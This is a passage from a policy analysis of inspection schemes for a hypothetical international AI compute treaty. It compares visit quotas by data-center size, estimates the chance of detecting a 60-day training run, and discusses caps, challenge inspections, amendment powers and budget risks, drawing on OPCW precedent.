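Under an equal quota, each state accepts 18 visits. A rule that requires 12 visits a year to each large site, four to each medium site and one to each small site results in 120 + 120 + 60 = 300 visits to A and 24 + 24 + 12 = 60 to B. The combined rule keeps the 12 visits to each large site, which add up to 120 for A and 24 for B. A's other 90 sites share a pool of 3 + 4.5 visits, rounded down to seven, for a total of 127. B's other 18 sites share three visits, for a total of 27.

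The table shows the chance that inspectors visit a given site at least once during a 60-day run there, calculated with the formula for randomly timed visits.

| Rule | Visits a year, A and B | Chance at a large site, A and B | Chance at a small site, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 18, spread evenly | 18 and 18 | 3% and 14% | 3% and 14% |
| Quota of 18, large sites only | 18 and 18 | 26% and 77% | 0% and 0% |
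| 12, 4 and 1 visits by size | 300 and 60 | 86% and 86% | 15% and 15% |
| Monthly visits plus a pool | 127 and 27 | 86% and 86% | 1% and 3% |

The combined rule gives the same protection at large sites as the full frequency rule with fewer than half the visits. Unlike an equal quota, it also treats A and B alike at the sites that matter most.

The saving comes entirely from medium and small sites. Inspectors would visit each one in A about once every 13 years on average, compared with every five or six years under an evenly spread quota. This may be tolerable at small sites. A site with just under 10,000 H100-equivalents needs more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, so a 60-day violation there would be much smaller than the runs this treaty is meant to stop. Visits to small sites would mainly check that nobody had moved the chips, and Scher and colleagues' notices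 of chip transfers would partly serve the same purpose.

Medium sites are the weak point. One with 50,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, and in A it would have about a 1% chance of being visited in that time. Making each medium site five times as likely as a small one to be drawn in the lottery would raise that chance only to about 3%.

A better fix is to guarantee each medium site one visit a year, at a random time, and leave only small sites in the pool. A would then receive 156 visits and B 33. One random visit a year has only a 15% chance of falling during a 60-day run, so the extra 29 visits to A would be much more useful once chips keep trustworthy records.

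Monthly visits are also too infrequent for the very largest data centers, which could finish a run within days. If two of A's ten large sites had a million H100-equivalents each, permanent inspectors at those two would replace 24 of the 127 visits.

### What could go wrong

A combined rule is harder to explain than "18 visits a year". Legislators would have to understand size classes, a pool formula, a weighted lottery and a list of exemptions, and opponents could attack any of them. The OPCW's experience suggests that inspectors can work with a complicated rule even when governments cannot agree on all of it. The OPCW introduced its lottery in 2007 as an interim measure until members agreed on a permanent method. They had not agreed on one when the 2011 revision appeared, and the OPCW was still using the interim method to plan visits for 2022.

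The cap also gives less reassurance than it seems to, because most visits fall outside it. In A, 120 of the 127 visits do, compared with only eight of 27 chemical inspections in India in 2013. If A doubled its number of sites in every class, the capped pool would rise from seven visits to 12, but total visits would rise from 127 to 252. Under this rule, a government would be assured that most of its data centers will rarely be inspected, but it would have no firm limit on all foreign visits.

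Disputes over size classes would be fiercer than under an ordinary frequency rule. A site in A with 100,000 H100-equivalents would receive 12 visits a year, while one with 99,000 would receive one every 13 years. Guaranteeing each medium site one visit a year would reduce the difference from about 150-fold to 12-fold. Negotiators could remove the jump by making visits proportional to compute for sites above some minimum size and using the pool only for smaller sites.

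A cap could also stop inspectors when they have most reason to go. For example, they might have used all seven of A's pool visits by September, when electricity data suggest that a medium site is running far harder than its owner reported. They could ask for a challenge inspection, but exempting such inspections from the cap helps little if A can block them, as the United States or China probably could under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

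A longer accounting period, which Wiesner proposed for nuclear tests, would help. A could accept 21 pool visits over three years, with no more than 12 in any one year, so inspectors could bring some forward, though they might still use them up. A separate allowance of visits for unexplained readings at declared sites would be more reliable if the inspectorate could use it without a vote. Four such visits a year would be few enough to limit harassment, and agreed triggers, such as a set difference between reported and measured power, would make it harder to invent a reason for a visit. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want for challenge inspections would serve the same purpose.

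### Who could change the numbers

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members and the director-general control different inspection numbers. The national cap is in the Verification Annex, which members can change without rewriting the whole convention. In 1999 they added a paragraph to another part of the annex, as the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records. Members set the total number of inspections through the budget. The director-general runs the lottery and reviews each year how many visits go to each risk group and how many are repeat visits.

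An AI treaty could divide the decisions in a similar way. The ceiling on pool visits affects sovereignty, so governments would want to control it. The weights in the lottery are a technical matter, and the inspectorate could adjust them as it learned which sites were riskiest. It is harder to decide who should set the boundaries between size classes. They need frequent revision as training methods improve, but lowering the boundary for large sites from 100,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents could bring A well over a hundred extra visits a year if many of its medium sites were above the new line.

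Scher and colleagues would let the training limits change after their agreement takes effect, and they keep the number of parties who must approve changes small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The executive council would at first have only two governments, which could agree on a revision in a day, but either could block a revision that would send more inspectors to its own data centers.

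The draft also provides for temporary technical changes, which could prevent a deadlock from leaving an old number in place during an emergency. If researchers published a method that cut the computation for a dangerous model by a factor of seven, the inspectorate could immediately raise visit frequencies for 90 days while the council decided whether to keep them. Governments would probably insist on a limit. For example, a temporary change could at most double the visits to any site, and the inspectorate could not renew it without the council's approval. The 90 days and the doubling are illustrations, but some such limit would be necessary, because the quota would be meaningless if the inspectorate could raise it indefinitely on its own.

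The inspection budget needs protection as well. For 2026, the OPCW approved 13% fewer inspections than the 241 India wanted, and 32 members were behind on their payments when it adopted that budget. A 13% cut to the 154 visits that A and B receive under the combined rule would remove 20 visits, twice as many as their two pools contain. If inspectors kept all the monthly visits to large sites, no visits would be left for the lottery that covers the other sites. A treaty could prevent this by guaranteeing money for a minimum number of pool visits, or by charging the owners of the largest data centers for the inspections their sites require.
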